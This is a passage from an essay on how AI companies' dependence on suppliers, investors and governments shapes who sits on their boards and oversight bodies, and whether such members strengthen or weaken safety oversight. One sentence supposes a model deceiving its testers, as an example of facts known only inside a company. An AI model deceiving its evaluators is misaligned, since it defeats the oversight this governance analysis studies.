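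Drees and Heugens collected the correlations that each study reported between dependence, these arrangements and their possible results. They averaged the correlations, giving more weight to larger samples, and used the averages to estimate eight equations. Each equation estimates the link between two variables while holding others constant, such as the organization's age and size. The resulting path coefficients are in standard deviations, a measure of how much a variable typically differs from its average. A coefficient of .08 means that when one variable is one standard deviation higher, the other tends to be .08 of a standard deviation higher.

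| Link | Path coefficient |
|---|---:|
| Dependence and board interlocks | .08 |
| Interlocks and the organization's autonomy | .19 |
| Interlocks and its legitimacy | .13 |
| Autonomy and performance | .12 |
| Legitimacy and performance | .02 (not statistically significant) |
| Interlocks and performance, apart from the paths above | −.13 |

The first three coefficients have the signs the theory predicts. Organizations that depend more on others have more interlocks, and those with more interlocks are more autonomous and more legitimate. But the effects are small. The average unadjusted correlation between dependence and interlocks was .17, so differences in dependence account for only about 3% of the differences in interlocks. What an AI company depends on would therefore be a poor guide to who is on its board. Distinguishing imbalance from mutual dependence didn't help either, since both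 had an average correlation of .10 with the formation of arrangements.

Legitimacy and performance had a simple correlation of .19, but almost none of it remained after controlling for other variables. Autonomy was associated with better performance. Multiplying .19 by .12 gives an indirect gain from interlocks of about .02, much smaller than the direct loss of .13. Drees and Heugens concluded that organizations may sometimes seek social acceptance for its own sake. A company about to sell shares might still benefit from legitimacy even if it never raised profits, because the company needs investors and regulators to accept it at that time.

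Correlations also can't establish which came first, since a company that is already independent and respected may find it easier to recruit well-connected directors. Some of the studies measured legitimacy partly by an organization's ties to powerful partners, so legitimacy may correlate with other ties partly because of how it was defined.

One result conflicts with the theory's starting point, that dependence reduces an organization's autonomy until the organization does something about it. In the data, more dependent organizations were more autonomous, with a path coefficient of .20 after accounting for interlocks and the other arrangements. The organizations may have found ways of coping that the studies didn't measure, or the measures of autonomy may have been poor. Either way, this is a reason for caution about the .19 for interlocks, which relies on the same measures.

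### The lab's autonomy and its overseers' independence

Drees and Heugens define autonomy as an organization's freedom to decide how to use its resources without regard to the demands of potential partners. The studies measured it in several ways, including independence from government and having enough cash to avoid relying on creditors. One measure counted manager-controlled companies as more autonomous than founder-controlled ones. None of these measures shows whether anyone inside a company can stop its managers from doing something dangerous.

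Suppose a lab appoints the former head of an agency that inspects AI models. The agency comes to trust the lab and inspects it half as often. In the theory's terms, the appointment has succeeded because the lab has become more autonomous. But the lab's safety committee has the same powers, receives the same reports, and is no more independent of the managers than before, and the lab now faces less scrutiny overall.

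Greater autonomy could also make a lab safer, because some outside pressure works against safety. If a lender threatens to withdraw a loan unless a model is released by June, a director who persuades the lender to wait gives the managers time to finish their safety tests, though they might use it to add features instead. The effect on safety therefore depends on whose pressure the new director relieves and on what the managers would do without that pressure.

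People chosen for their connections may also not be good at supervision. *Fitting in as an outsider* (2021), a study of 230 American nonprofit healthcare organizations, contrasts two explanations for outside board members. In agency theory, which concerns people who manage things on others' behalf, outsiders are there to monitor the managers, while in resource dependence theory they are there to gather resources. Outsiders on the same board could do both, but the two roles involve different skills and incentives. For example, a director who joined to attract donors may not want to publicize the hospital's failures.

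Evidence from hospitals gives this worry some support. According to Drexel LeBow's *Control Without Ownership*, a summary of research by Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios, nonprofit hospitals have unusually large boards that include members with conflicts of interest, and these boards are weaker than those of for-profit hospitals. The researchers also found that financially weak nonprofit hospitals were half as likely to be taken over as for-profit ones, and they attributed much of the gap to the strength of oversight. Choosing members to bring in money, as many of Pfeffer's hospitals did, would probably produce large, well-connected boards.

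Hospital boards are an imperfect comparison for AI companies. The hospital researchers see board members' lack of a financial stake as a weakness, since people with money at risk have more reason to watch the managers. Anthropic's trustees have no stake by design, because people overseeing safety may have to recommend something that loses money. Hospital boards could therefore be bad at preventing financial waste without being bad at preventing harm to patients.

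Emerson's rule is more useful here than the measures of autonomy because it applies directly to overseers and managers. An oversight body has power over managers if they need something only it can provide, such as its consent to a release. The managers have power over the body if its members rely on them for information, staff or prestige. A new member changes this relationship by bringing something the managers need, or by giving the body a source of information that the managers don't control.

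Appointing a prominent outsider to the board could co-opt safety oversight or extend its reach. If a company needs a new member's reputation to reassure investors before a stock listing, that member's threat to resign could persuade managers to delay a dangerous model. The threat would lose much of its force after the listing, when the company needed the reputation less. An oversight body's right to block releases would keep its force, because managers would need the body's consent for every new model.

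## What AI companies depend on and whom they have appointed

Anthropic's stock listing in November 2026 shows unusually clearly what an AI company needs from others, because American law requires a company to disclose its main contracts, debts and shareholders before it sells shares to the public. OpenAI is still private, so the figures for it are rougher. Both companies rely on a few suppliers for computing capacity and on investors for money, and both need governments and the public to tolerate their work. If resource dependence theory describes them well, their boards should include people from these groups.

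### Computing capacity and capital

Anthropic trains and runs its models largely on chips in other companies' data centers. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the company had signed for $895.4 billion of computing capacity and infrastructure. Of this, it must pay at least $121.3 billion to Google by 2033, $110.0 billion to Amazon by 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft by 2033, even if it never uses the capacity. Spread evenly over the contracts, these minimums come to about $34 billion a year, or half of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Such commitments give a company a strong reason not to hold back a finished model, since a delay would reduce its revenue but not its minimum payments.

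Anthropic buys from many suppliers, which weakens any one supplier's power over it. It agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which also develops rival models. Zinner (2026) explained in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that either company can end that arrangement on 90 days' notice from early 2027. The largest suppliers also depend on Anthropic. Sean calculated that Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon make up about 19% of the signed orders that Amazon's cloud business has yet to fulfill.

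The suppliers are also investors, lenders and sales channels. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, put Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%. Amazon also holds loans that it could convert into shares, raising its stake to 23.6%. In 2023 Anthropic made 11% of its revenue from sales through cloud providers, and by January to September 2026 that share had grown to 44%. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors."

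Some of the financing depends on how the business performs. Google promised Anthropic up to $20 billion in further funding, part of it tied to revenue targets, and Amazon promised up to $15 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. The chip company Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, instead of cash rent for its equipment. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the interest is added to the debt and that, under the contract, the rate rises to 13% for notes issued in a "breach period."

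Anthropic needs investors less urgently now than it did before the listing. It received about $91.6 billion from the public offering and sold another $26.0 billion of shares privately to seven suppliers (Anthropic, 2026). According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), it expected to keep about $117 billion after fees. That money and the $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments it held at the end of September would cover the following year's $70.7 billion of commitments three and a half times. Any leverage a trustee's reputation provided before the listing has therefore probably weakened.

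OpenAI's commitments are similar in size. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) lists $730.4 billion in signed contracts for computing power, about three-quarters of it with Oracle and Microsoft. The total includes optional spending up to the contracts' limits, and nobody outside the companies knows how much OpenAI could cancel. OpenAI's suppliers invest in it too. Microsoft is one of its largest shareholders, and in late 2025 The Information reported that OpenAI was in talks to raise at least $10 billion from Amazon and use its chips.

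### Government and public trust

Governments matter to these companies much more as authorities than as customers. In 2025 the US Defense Department awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The full amount would equal about 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. But Pfeffer and Salancik also asked whether an organization could keep working without a resource, and by that standard government permission is critical. In early 2026 the department labeled Anthropic a risk to its supply chain after the two disagreed over limits on military use of the company's models. The label threatened Anthropic's sales to other military contractors as well as its own contract. A federal court in California ruled in August that the label was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

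OpenAI needed the cooperation of two state attorneys general for its 2025 reorganization, which gave them influence over the transaction even though they owned none of the company. The reorganization left the Foundation with shares worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's chairman in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025).

Companies give things up for public trust, though no filing lists it. In October 2026 Anthropic said it would put 5% of its shares into a philanthropic fund that might also support people harmed by AI, such as workers who lose their jobs. It may have done so out of conviction, or because it expects to disrupt the labor market and needs the goodwill of those affected.

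### Appointments and departures since 2021

The table lists outsiders who joined the two companies' oversight bodies and boards. It leaves out the companies' founders and several OpenAI directors with careers in technology, law or philanthropy.

| Person | Joined | Background | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's boards** | | | |
| Will Hurd | May 2021 | Former CIA officer and member of Congress | Left in 2023 |
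| Larry Summers | November 2023 | Economist and former Treasury secretary | Left in November 2025 |
| Paul Nakasone | June 2024 | Retired general who led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command | Serving; also on the Safety and Security Committee |
| Zico Kolter | August 2024 | Machine learning professor | Serving on the Foundation's board; chairs the committee |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | January 2025 | Head of Global Infrastructure Partners, an investment firm owned by BlackRock | Serving |
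| David Vélez | July 2026 | Founder of Nubank and former venture capitalist | Serving |
| Robin Vince | July 2026 | Chief executive of BNY after 26 years at Goldman Sachs | Serving |
| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | Alignment researcher who worked for a US government AI center | Serving on the Foundation's board and the committee |
| **Anthropic's Trust** | | | |
| Jason Matheny | 2023 | Head of the research organization RAND and former national security official | Left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work |
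| Paul Christiano | 2023 | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | Left in April 2024 for a government post |
| Neil Buddy Shah | 2023 | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Serving as chair |
| Kanika Bahl | 2023 | Head of the development charity Evidence Action | Left by July 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | 2023 | Head of a charity in the effective altruism movement | Left by July 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | June 2025 | Head of a defense and foreign policy think tank | Serving |
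| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | January 2026 | Former state supreme court justice | Left in August 2026 to become an Anthropic executive |
| Ben Bernanke | July 2026 | Economist and former Federal Reserve chair | Serving |
| Christopher Stubbs | October 2026 | Harvard astrophysicist and adviser to the government | Serving |
| **Anthropic's board** | | | |
| Jay Kreps | May 2024 | Co-founder of the software company Confluent | Left in May 2026, probably over a conflict of interest |
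| Reed Hastings | May 2025 | Co-founder of Netflix | Serving in October |
| Chris Liddell | February 2026 | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors; White House official under Trump | Serving in October |
| Vas Narasimhan | April 2026 | Chief executive of Novartis | Serving in October |

The two bankers' career details come from *AI丨OpenAI董事局添兩名金融界巨頭*, in the Hong Kong business newspaper 信報財經新聞. The table also leaves out advisers such as Driscoll, whose post OpenAI created for him.

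The Trust has four members and one empty seat. In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Kahn (2026) attributed the vacancy to Cuéllar's departure. The seat was still empty when Anthropic issued its final prospectus in November.

Anthropic's board also had a vacancy in October, five months after Kreps resigned. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous author loops (2026), notes that the empty seat was one of the four the Trust fills. While it was empty, the trustees had chosen only three of the six sitting directors. The other three were the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, who run the company, and the venture capitalist Yasmin Razavi. Under the charter in force before the listing, Dario Amodei could break a tied vote as chief executive. The Trust therefore had the right to appoint a majority of the board, but its appointees could not outvote the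 other directors until the seat was filled.

### Counting the trustees by background

The Trust's membership shifted toward defense, government and finance between 2023 and December 2026, but the size of the shift depends on how one classifies Matheny and Stubbs. Matheny ran RAND, which does much of its research for the US government, and had earlier held national security posts, but he had already published work on reducing the risk of human extinction in 2007. Stubbs is known for helping to show that the universe's expansion is accelerating, but he also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defense and technology.

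| How to classify people | Defense, government or finance, 2023 | The same, 2026 | Technical AI safety, 2023 | The same, 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| By main career | 1 of 5 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 4 |
| As above, but Stubbs counts as defense | 1 of 5 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 4 |
| By main career, but Matheny counts as AI safety | 0 of 5 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 4 |
| By main career, but any natural or computer scientist counts as AI safety | 1 of 5 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 4 |

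In the top row, Matheny is the only founding trustee counted under defense, government or finance, and Fontaine and Bernanke are the two counted there in 2026. Christiano is the only founding trustee counted under technical AI safety. The share from defense, government and finance rises by at least 30 percentage points under every rule. The fall in technical safety expertise disappears only in the bottom row, which is hard to defend because it counts Stubbs as a technical safety expert. Stubbs has written about whether scientists can reproduce research done with AI, which is a different problem from keeping an AI system under control.

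With so few trustees, a single appointment can greatly change the mix of backgrounds. In July 2026, when Cuéllar still held a seat, three of the four members came from defense, government or finance even without Stubbs. If an alignment researcher took the vacant seat, technical safety would return to one member in five, its share at the founding. Anthropic's registration statement describes the trustees as having expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise." Fontaine, Bernanke and Shah cover the last three subjects well, so AI safety is the obvious gap.

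OpenAI's board, by contrast, has gained both members from defense or finance and members with technical safety expertise. NTD's *Sam Altman Returns to OpenAI’s Board of Directors Amid Reshuffle* lists the seven members it had when Altman rejoined in March 2024. Summers was the only one with a career mainly in government or finance, and none worked on technical AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation's board of eleven now includes four people from defense or finance (Nakasone, Ogunlesi, Vélez and Vince) and two with technical safety expertise (Kolter and Christiano). These categories are imperfect, since the Foundation also credits Christiano with government experience under two administrations.

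### Suppliers with shares but no votes

Neither company's board includes an executive from any of its main suppliers of chips or computing capacity. Anthropic instead issued its suppliers Class N shares, which carry the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but almost no voting rights. The shares generally gain a vote only when a supplier sells them to an unrelated buyer. Anthropic describes the holders as "primarily strategic business partners." AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the investment arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC bought such shares alongside the public offering. Google and Nvidia committed $10 billion each, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026).

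The founders did not need non-voting shares to keep Amazon and Google from electing directors. If every Class N share could vote, the two companies would have about 28% of the votes attached to ordinary shares. Ordinary shares together carry only 49.9% of the votes on general matters, so Amazon and Google would control about 14% of the total. The founders' 50.1% would still decide three board seats, and the Trust would fill the other four.

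Competition law is a better explanation. Google and Amazon sell AI models that compete with Anthropic's, so the ban on competitors sharing directors could apply to them. Regulators are also less likely to worry about a shareholder without a vote, though they may still have concerns. Lichtenberg reported that Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such investments as head of the Federal Trade Commission, still saw in the stakes "the deep kind of conflicts" that had concerned regulators.

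OpenAI tried a different arrangement with Microsoft after the crisis of November 2023, giving it a non-voting observer seat on the board. This let a Microsoft representative attend meetings and receive confidential information. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, saying that the new board had made enough progress that the role was no longer necessary. Competition authorities in the United States and Europe were examining Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI at the time. Christiano's observer seat serves the nonprofit instead, so an observer seat can give information to either a supplier or an oversight body.

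These arrangements fit Pfeffer and Salancik's advice to choose the least constraining tie that will work. The suppliers' shares give them a stake in Anthropic's survival, and Anthropic gives up no board seat. But a supplier can influence a decision without having a director on the board. Suppose Anthropic's directors are considering delaying a model by six months because of a safety problem, and the delay would make the company miss a revenue target in its agreement with Google. Google could then defer some of its funding. Anthropic's managers would know this when they argued for an early release, even if nobody from Google had contacted them.

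Outsiders can't tell how often this might happen. Rijo found that Anthropic redacted the revenue targets in the contracts it published, and Anthropic says it has exceeded those targets in the past. Zinner cautioned that a supplier's contractual rights are not evidence that it has used them to apply pressure. Still, looking only at who sits on Anthropic's oversight bodies would miss the company's largest dependence.

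### Whether appointments follow dependences

The lack of supplier executives counts against the simplest version of resource dependence theory, in which a company gives board seats to whoever controls what it needs most. The evidence on investors and governments fits the theory better. Ogunlesi, whose firm invests in data centers and energy, joined OpenAI's board a week before the company and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centers. Fontaine became a trustee about a month before Anthropic won its defense contract, and Nakasone joined OpenAI's board a year before OpenAI won its own defense contract. Bernanke was appointed in July 2026, the month after Anthropic confidentially filed its first draft registration statement.

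These coincidences are weak evidence because the companies have so many needs that almost any appointment will fall near an important deal. Anthropic announced Stubbs's appointment five days before it published its registration statement, but few investors would buy shares because an astrophysicist had become a trustee. Hurd's appointment also fits the pattern poorly, because he joined OpenAI in 2021, well before ChatGPT made the company a major concern in Washington. OpenAI may have foreseen that it would need political support there, but the same explanation could be given for any early appointment.

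The theory also becomes impossible to test if public trust counts as a resource without further limits, because it would then fit the appointment of any respected person. Christiano's appointment could be OpenAI's attempt to borrow the reputation of a well-known alignment researcher, and a banker's could be an attempt to reassure investors. Christiano did try to limit any such benefit, writing in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the decision was "not an endorsement or criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular" and that AI companies were not on course to reduce the danger to an acceptable level.

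The need for expertise could explain many of the same appointments. Nakasone knows how governments break into computer networks, and Bernanke knows financial crises. Separating expertise from connections would require comparing them with equally knowledgeable experts who had fewer contacts. An academic specialist in automation might know more than Bernanke about how AI affects jobs, but a bank regulator would give that specialist's call less attention. If companies and trustees repeatedly chose the better-connected of two similar experts, that would be evidence for resource dependence.

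Preparation for a stock listing explains the timing of some appointments better than a general need for capital, which both companies have had for years. American stock exchanges require listed companies to have an audit committee of independent directors who can read financial statements. Vélez and Vince would help OpenAI meet this requirement. Liddell has directly relevant experience, having been finance chief of General Motors when it returned to the stock market in 2010. But he also served in Trump's first White House and joined Anthropic's board when the company's relations with the Defense Department were deteriorating, so Anthropic may have chosen him for his political connections as well as his financial experience. The audit rules can't explain Bernanke's appointment as a trustee, because trustees don't sit on the board's committees.

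Some appointments may have depended on who was available. Retired officials have time and fewer conflicts of interest. Nakasone joined OpenAI about four months after leaving the government. Technical safety researchers are often harder to appoint because many work for an AI company, own shares in one or advise a government that regulates AI companies. The rule against trustees with a financial stake also excludes Anthropic's researchers and many former ones. A shortage of eligible people could therefore leave the Trust without a safety researcher even if the trustees were looking for one.

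Resource dependence theory usually treats appointments as choices by managers, but Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors. The company's needs can affect the Trust only if the trustees share the managers' concerns, want to help the company, or choose from candidates the managers suggest. The most informative evidence would be the lists of candidates for each vacancy, including anyone who declined. If trustees approached several alignment researchers before choosing Stubbs, for example, his appointment would be better evidence of who was willing to serve than of what Anthropic depended on.

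## How a well-connected member may extend an oversight body's reach

The reason for an appointment doesn't settle what the new member will do. Trustees might pick someone whose name reassures investors, and that person might then notice a danger the managers had missed. A well-connected member can offer an oversight body four main things: information that the others lack, access to government officials, a specialist skill, and a reputation that makes objections harder for managers to ignore. Any of these can extend the body's reach, but they can also help the company without improving oversight. Most research on connected directors has measured only what companies gain.

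### Information that others lack

An oversight body gets most of its information about a company from the managers, who decide what to report and how to describe it. A member with other sources may notice when something is missing. Suppose the managers assure a safety committee that nobody has tried to steal their newest model. A former intelligence chief who knows how such thefts usually start could ask whether anyone has looked for particular warning signs. If nobody has, the committee can ask for a search before the model's release.

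Secrecy laws limit what former officials can pass on, and their knowledge goes out of date after they leave office. A bigger problem is that the most important facts about a model, such as whether it deceived its testers last week, are usually known only inside the company, so the committee cannot learn them from contacts in Washington.

Kang and Zhang (2018), in *Do Outside Directors with Government Experience Create Value?*, describe the information former officials bring to boards as knowledge of the policy process, which is otherwise expensive and hard for companies to get. Cuéllar had plenty of this knowledge when he became an Anthropic trustee, having co-led California's working group on the most advanced AI models. He could have extended the Trust's reach by using it to point out risks that the company was neglecting. He could also have used it to help Anthropic prepare for new laws,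 which would mainly have helped the company.

### Access to officials

Officials are more likely to take a call from someone they know. Suppose Anthropic's trustees doubted the managers' claim that a new model couldn't help anyone build a biological weapon. A trustee with friends in government might persuade a national laboratory to test the model, giving the trustees a second opinion.

But the laboratory would need access to the model, which the managers control. A trustee who gave confidential test results to an agency without the company's consent might also break a legal duty. Unless an oversight body has its own right to consult outsiders, its members may be able to use their contacts only when the managers agree. The managers will agree most readily when a member is using those contacts to seek a contract or lighter regulation for the company.

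A former official's access also fades. Lester, Hillman and colleagues (2008), in *Former government officials as outside directors*, studied what made some former officials more attractive to company boards than others between 1988 and 2003. Each additional year in government raised the likelihood of a board seat by 3.9%. Tulane University's *Company Boards Cool to Bush Administrators* summarizes the results by office and party. Other things being equal, former cabinet officers were more than twice as likely as former senators to become directors, and more than five times as likely as former representatives. When the opposing party held the White House and both houses of Congress, a former official's likelihood of joining a board fell by about 30%. It did not change significantly when the opposing party held only some of them.

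These figures measure whom companies hired, not whether the hires gave them access to officials. The most natural explanation is that companies wanted access and expected less of it from people whose party had lost power. In Tulane University's summary, Albert Cannella, one of the researchers, raised the possibility that "some board appointments are more payoffs than investments." In that case, a seat would reward what the official had done in office.

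Which party is in power probably matters less for a career soldier such as Nakasone or a central banker such as Bernanke. They will lose their contacts more gradually, as former colleagues retire.

### Specialist skill

A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training. Anyone who steals them can run a copy of the model and remove its safeguards, so a release policy gives little protection if a foreign government can take the weights. Most directors can't judge whether a company's defenses would stop a government. If managers report that they have encrypted the weights, a security expert on the committee would know to ask how many employees can still copy them and whether anyone has staged a theft to test the defenses. The committee could then reject a plan it would otherwise have approved.

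Security expertise covers only some of the body's work, since knowing how to protect a model's weights from theft doesn't help much in judging whether the model is safe. An oversight body can also get expert advice without giving anyone a seat. When OpenAI formed its safety committee, it retained two former cybersecurity officials, Rob Joyce and John Carlin, as outside advisers. Nakasone's seat adds a vote and a stronger claim to see internal reports, which would matter much more if managers disliked his advice than if they welcomed it.

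A member's skill may also help the managers with their work, as Anthropic expects Bernanke's expertise to help its economic research. That research may be valuable to the public, but contributing to it is closer to consulting than to oversight. His contribution would extend the Trust's reach if, for example, he learned through the research that the company was playing down a risk to workers and the trustees then raised this with the directors.

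### Standing

If Anthropic's directors rejected the trustees' advice to delay a model and Bernanke resigned in protest, newspapers around the world would report it and bank regulators would take notice. The managers might accept a delay to avoid that, even if they thought the advice was wrong.

The threat works only if the managers believe the member would leave and be free to explain why. Leaving also means giving up the seat, so a member can do it only once. A member whose reputation is now tied to the company may be reluctant to admit that joining was a mistake. According to Morley and colleagues, the internal rules of Anthropic's Trust are meant to combine the trustees' independence with a close working relationship with the company, and frequent threats would spoil that relationship.

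A member's reputation can alarm some audiences even as it impresses others. After OpenAI appointed Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), Edward Snowden, who leaked NSA documents in 2013, wrote, "Do not ever trust OpenAI or its products" (Roytburg, 2024). Even if Nakasone had examined a model carefully, his approval would not reassure people who share this view.

Research on stock listings helps explain why companies want prestigious directors, whether or not those directors ever object to anything. Investors find it hard to judge a company that is new to the market. Trevis Certo argued in 2003 that a respected person's willingness to join the board can signal quality, because that person has a reputation to lose. Certo, Daily and Dalton studied new listings in *Signaling Firm Value through Board Structure* (2001) because research on boards in general had found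 no systematic link with performance. They measured success by underpricing, which is how far the offering price falls below the share price once trading begins. Underpricing reflects what investors will pay and does not measure how well directors supervise anyone.

The company benefits from this signal as soon as it announces the appointment, and a famous trustee would reassure investors even if they never disagreed with the managers. Oversight benefits only later, if a dispute arises and the member pursues it.

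Managers may avoid candidates who seem likely to challenge them. *Shoot for the stars?* followed 210 companies for five years after they listed between 2001 and 2004. It examined how the wish for a prestigious new director competed with chief executives' and directors' concern for their own power and status. Prestigious chief executives and prestigious directors viewed such recruits differently, and the risk of losing power or status affected their views. A prominent director's appointment could therefore mean that managers welcome scrutiny, or that they expected little from that person.

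### The reasons the companies gave

The announcements for Nakasone, Fontaine, Cuéllar and Bernanke mostly emphasized skill.

| Member | What the company or Trust emphasized | Closest channel |
|---|---|---|
| Nakasone | Protecting model weights, training supercomputers and customers' data; using AI to detect cyberattacks | Skill |
| Fontaine | Experience at the National Security Council, the State Department, Congress and the Defense Policy Board; geopolitical risk | Skill and information |
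| Cuéllar | Law, governance and international affairs; how governments and institutions are adopting AI | Skill and information |
| Bernanke | Study of economic shocks; leadership in the 2008 crisis; independence and judgment | Skill, and perhaps standing |

None of the announcements mentioned access to officials, though all four people had it. This doesn't prove that access was unimportant, because a company that advertised a new member's contacts would invite accusations of buying influence. Standing is also awkward to mention. The closest thing to a mention of it is a remark by the Trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who praised Bernanke's "expertise, independence, and sound judgment" at the Federal Reserve and called that the standard for trustees.

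Some of the reasons given for these appointments don't concern oversight. OpenAI (2024) hoped that Nakasone would help it understand how AI could defend hospitals, schools and banks against cyberattacks, which is a use for its products. In Anthropic's announcement, Dario Amodei linked Fontaine's appointment to a belief that democratic nations should keep their lead in AI. That is a goal for the trustees to pursue, and it could conflict with caution if delaying one of Anthropic's models helped a competitor in China.

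OpenAI's reasons for choosing Nakasone are the easiest to check, because the company named particular things to protect. If the committee's records showed that security had improved at his urging, the appointment would have done what the company said it would. Anthropic hoped Cuéllar would help it "navigate" a world of rapid AI adoption, and success at that is much harder to define.

### What connected directors do for companies

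In Kang and Zhang's sample of listed American companies, the share with a former government official on the board rose from 31% in 1990 to 55% in 2007. The management scholar Amy Hillman reported in 2005 that companies in more heavily regulated industries tended to have more politicians on their boards, as resource dependence theory predicts.

Investors often see politically connected directors as valuable. In *Do Politically Connected Boards Affect Firm Value?*, Goldman, Rocholl and So (2009) collected the political histories of directors at large American companies in the S&P 500. When a company announced the nomination of a politically connected director, its share price tended to rise more than market movements would predict. PLANSPONSOR, a trade publication on pensions, reported that this held for nominations from 1981 to 2005 whether or not the nominee had relevant expertise, which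 is some evidence that investors valued the connections themselves.

The disputed presidential election of 2000 allowed Goldman and colleagues to test this in another way. In the week after the vote, companies whose boards had only Republican ties gained nearly 3%, while those with only Democratic ties lost nearly 3%. The court battle over Florida then moved prices in both directions:

| Event in December 2000 | Companies with Democratic ties | Companies with Republican ties |
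|---|---:|---:|
| A Florida court orders a recount, which seems to favor the Democrats | +1.45% | −1.26% |
| The day after the US Supreme Court stops the recount | −1.63% | +0.32% |

Government contracts are one likely source of this value. Goldman, Rocholl and So (2013), in *Politically Connected Boards of Directors and The Allocation of Procurement Contracts*, found that after Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994, companies with Republican ties received many more contracts and those with Democratic ties received many fewer. The result held after they accounted for industry, which matters because a new majority may also favor whole industries. *Political Connections and Government Contracting*, an international study, found that companies won defense contracts worth about 40% more when their management included former military personnel from the country awarding the contract.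 The effect was stronger for high-ranking personnel.

Connections seem to help most where officials have discretion. Lee's *Effects of Government-to-Contractor Revolving Door Directors on Customer Relationship Performance* covers 1,677 listed American companies that sold to governments between 2005 and 2021. Former officials on the board helped companies win government customers, keep them and sell more to them, but helped less when the customers preferred competitive bidding. Few detailed rules exist for advanced AI, which leaves officials a lot of discretion, so an AI company might gain more than most from a director those officials trust.

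Kang and Zhang found less favorable results in a study of 20,101 appointments of outside directors from 1990 to 2007. When a company appointed a former official, its shares fell by an average of 0.56% over the three days around the announcement. Companies with such directors also earned lower returns on their assets than others in their industries. Kang and Zhang counted anyone who had worked for a government agency, including people with little political influence, which may explain why their results seem to contradict those of Goldman and colleagues. The losses largely disappeared when the director had political connections, when the company sold a lot to the government, or when it operated in a regulated industry. Anthropic and OpenAI probably resemble the regulated companies, since they need governments more as authorities than as customers.

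German evidence suggests the type of seat may matter. Janssen (2014), in *Do Election Results Affect the Value of Politically Connected Firms?*, repeated the American election study with 160 German companies and the close federal election of 2005. Political ties had little effect on share prices. Large German companies have a management board that runs the business and a supervisory board that checks and advises it, and nearly all the politicians sat on supervisory boards. Janssen thought this probably explained the difference from the United States. If so, a politician on a body that only supervises may be worth less to the company, which would be mildly encouraging for bodies like Anthropic's Trust. But the two largest parties governed together after the election, and the lack of a clear winner may also explain the small effect.

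### From company gains to better oversight

A higher share price or a new contract doesn't measure safety, and some benefits to companies may come from weaker public oversight. Kang and Zhang found that antitrust authorities were less likely to challenge a merger when the buyer had a former official on its board. These directors may have steered their companies away from illegal mergers, or the authorities may have been more lenient toward people they knew. Either would have pleased shareholders, but only avoiding illegal mergers would have protected the public.

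Defense contractors tend to earn more than other companies in their industries, but *Political Connections of the Boards of Directors & Contractors' Excessive Profits* (2014) reports that this excess was smaller among contractors with politically connected boards. The finding is evidence against the simplest theory of corruption, in which connections always help companies at the public's expense, though it doesn't show whether the connected directors restrained the managers.

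Kang and Zhang came closer to measuring supervision by looking at attendance. Former officials were more likely than other outside directors to have poor attendance at board meetings, especially if they sat on several boards or had social ties to the chief executive. The problem was less severe at regulated companies and major government suppliers. Someone who misses a meeting can't question the managers there, so prominence can make a member less useful by filling their calendar. AI companies could easily publish attendance records, but these would only show that a member was present.

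A Chinese study used a better design for judging oversight. At the end of 2013, a new regulation, part of an anticorruption campaign, led many politically connected independent directors to resign. *Value of Politically Connected Independent Directors* (Zhang, 2019) found that corporate governance improved after companies replaced them, while operating performance did not change. Because the regulation prompted the resignations, trouble at particular companies is less likely to have caused both the departures and the later improvement. The result suggests that the connected directors had been worse supervisors than their replacements. Still, the anticorruption campaign may have improved governance in other ways, and political connections in China can work very differently from those of a retired American general.

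AI companies have appointed too few people for a similar comparison, so the evidence would have to come from particular decisions and would differ by channel. Evidence for the information channel might be a member raising a danger before managers had reported it. Evidence for access might be an agency's test changing a release. Skill would be the best explanation if a member found a flaw that the company's own experts had missed, and standing would be the best explanation if managers reversed a refusal after a member threatened to resign.

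Suppose OpenAI's managers rejected a burdensome limit on which employees could copy a model's weights, Nakasone objected at the next committee meeting, and the company adopted the limit a month later. If no theft or new law had prompted the change, this would be good evidence that his presence had extended the committee's reach. The evidence would be stronger if the managers had already rejected the same argument from an outside adviser such as Joyce, because the expertise would then have been available without the appointment, and the difference would have come from Nakasone's vote or his standing.

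## How a member may carry an outside interest into oversight

A member who extends an oversight body's reach on one subject can still bias its judgment on another. Suppose OpenAI has built a model that finds flaws in software. The Defense Department wants it immediately, but OpenAI's testers ask the Safety and Security Committee for three more months. Three imaginary members vote against the delay. Ames owns shares in a contractor that plans to resell the model to the department. Boyd has no such shares but works for a defense institute and doesn't want to disappoint its partners at the Pentagon. Cole is retired and has nobody to please, but sincerely believes that the greatest danger is China getting such a model first.

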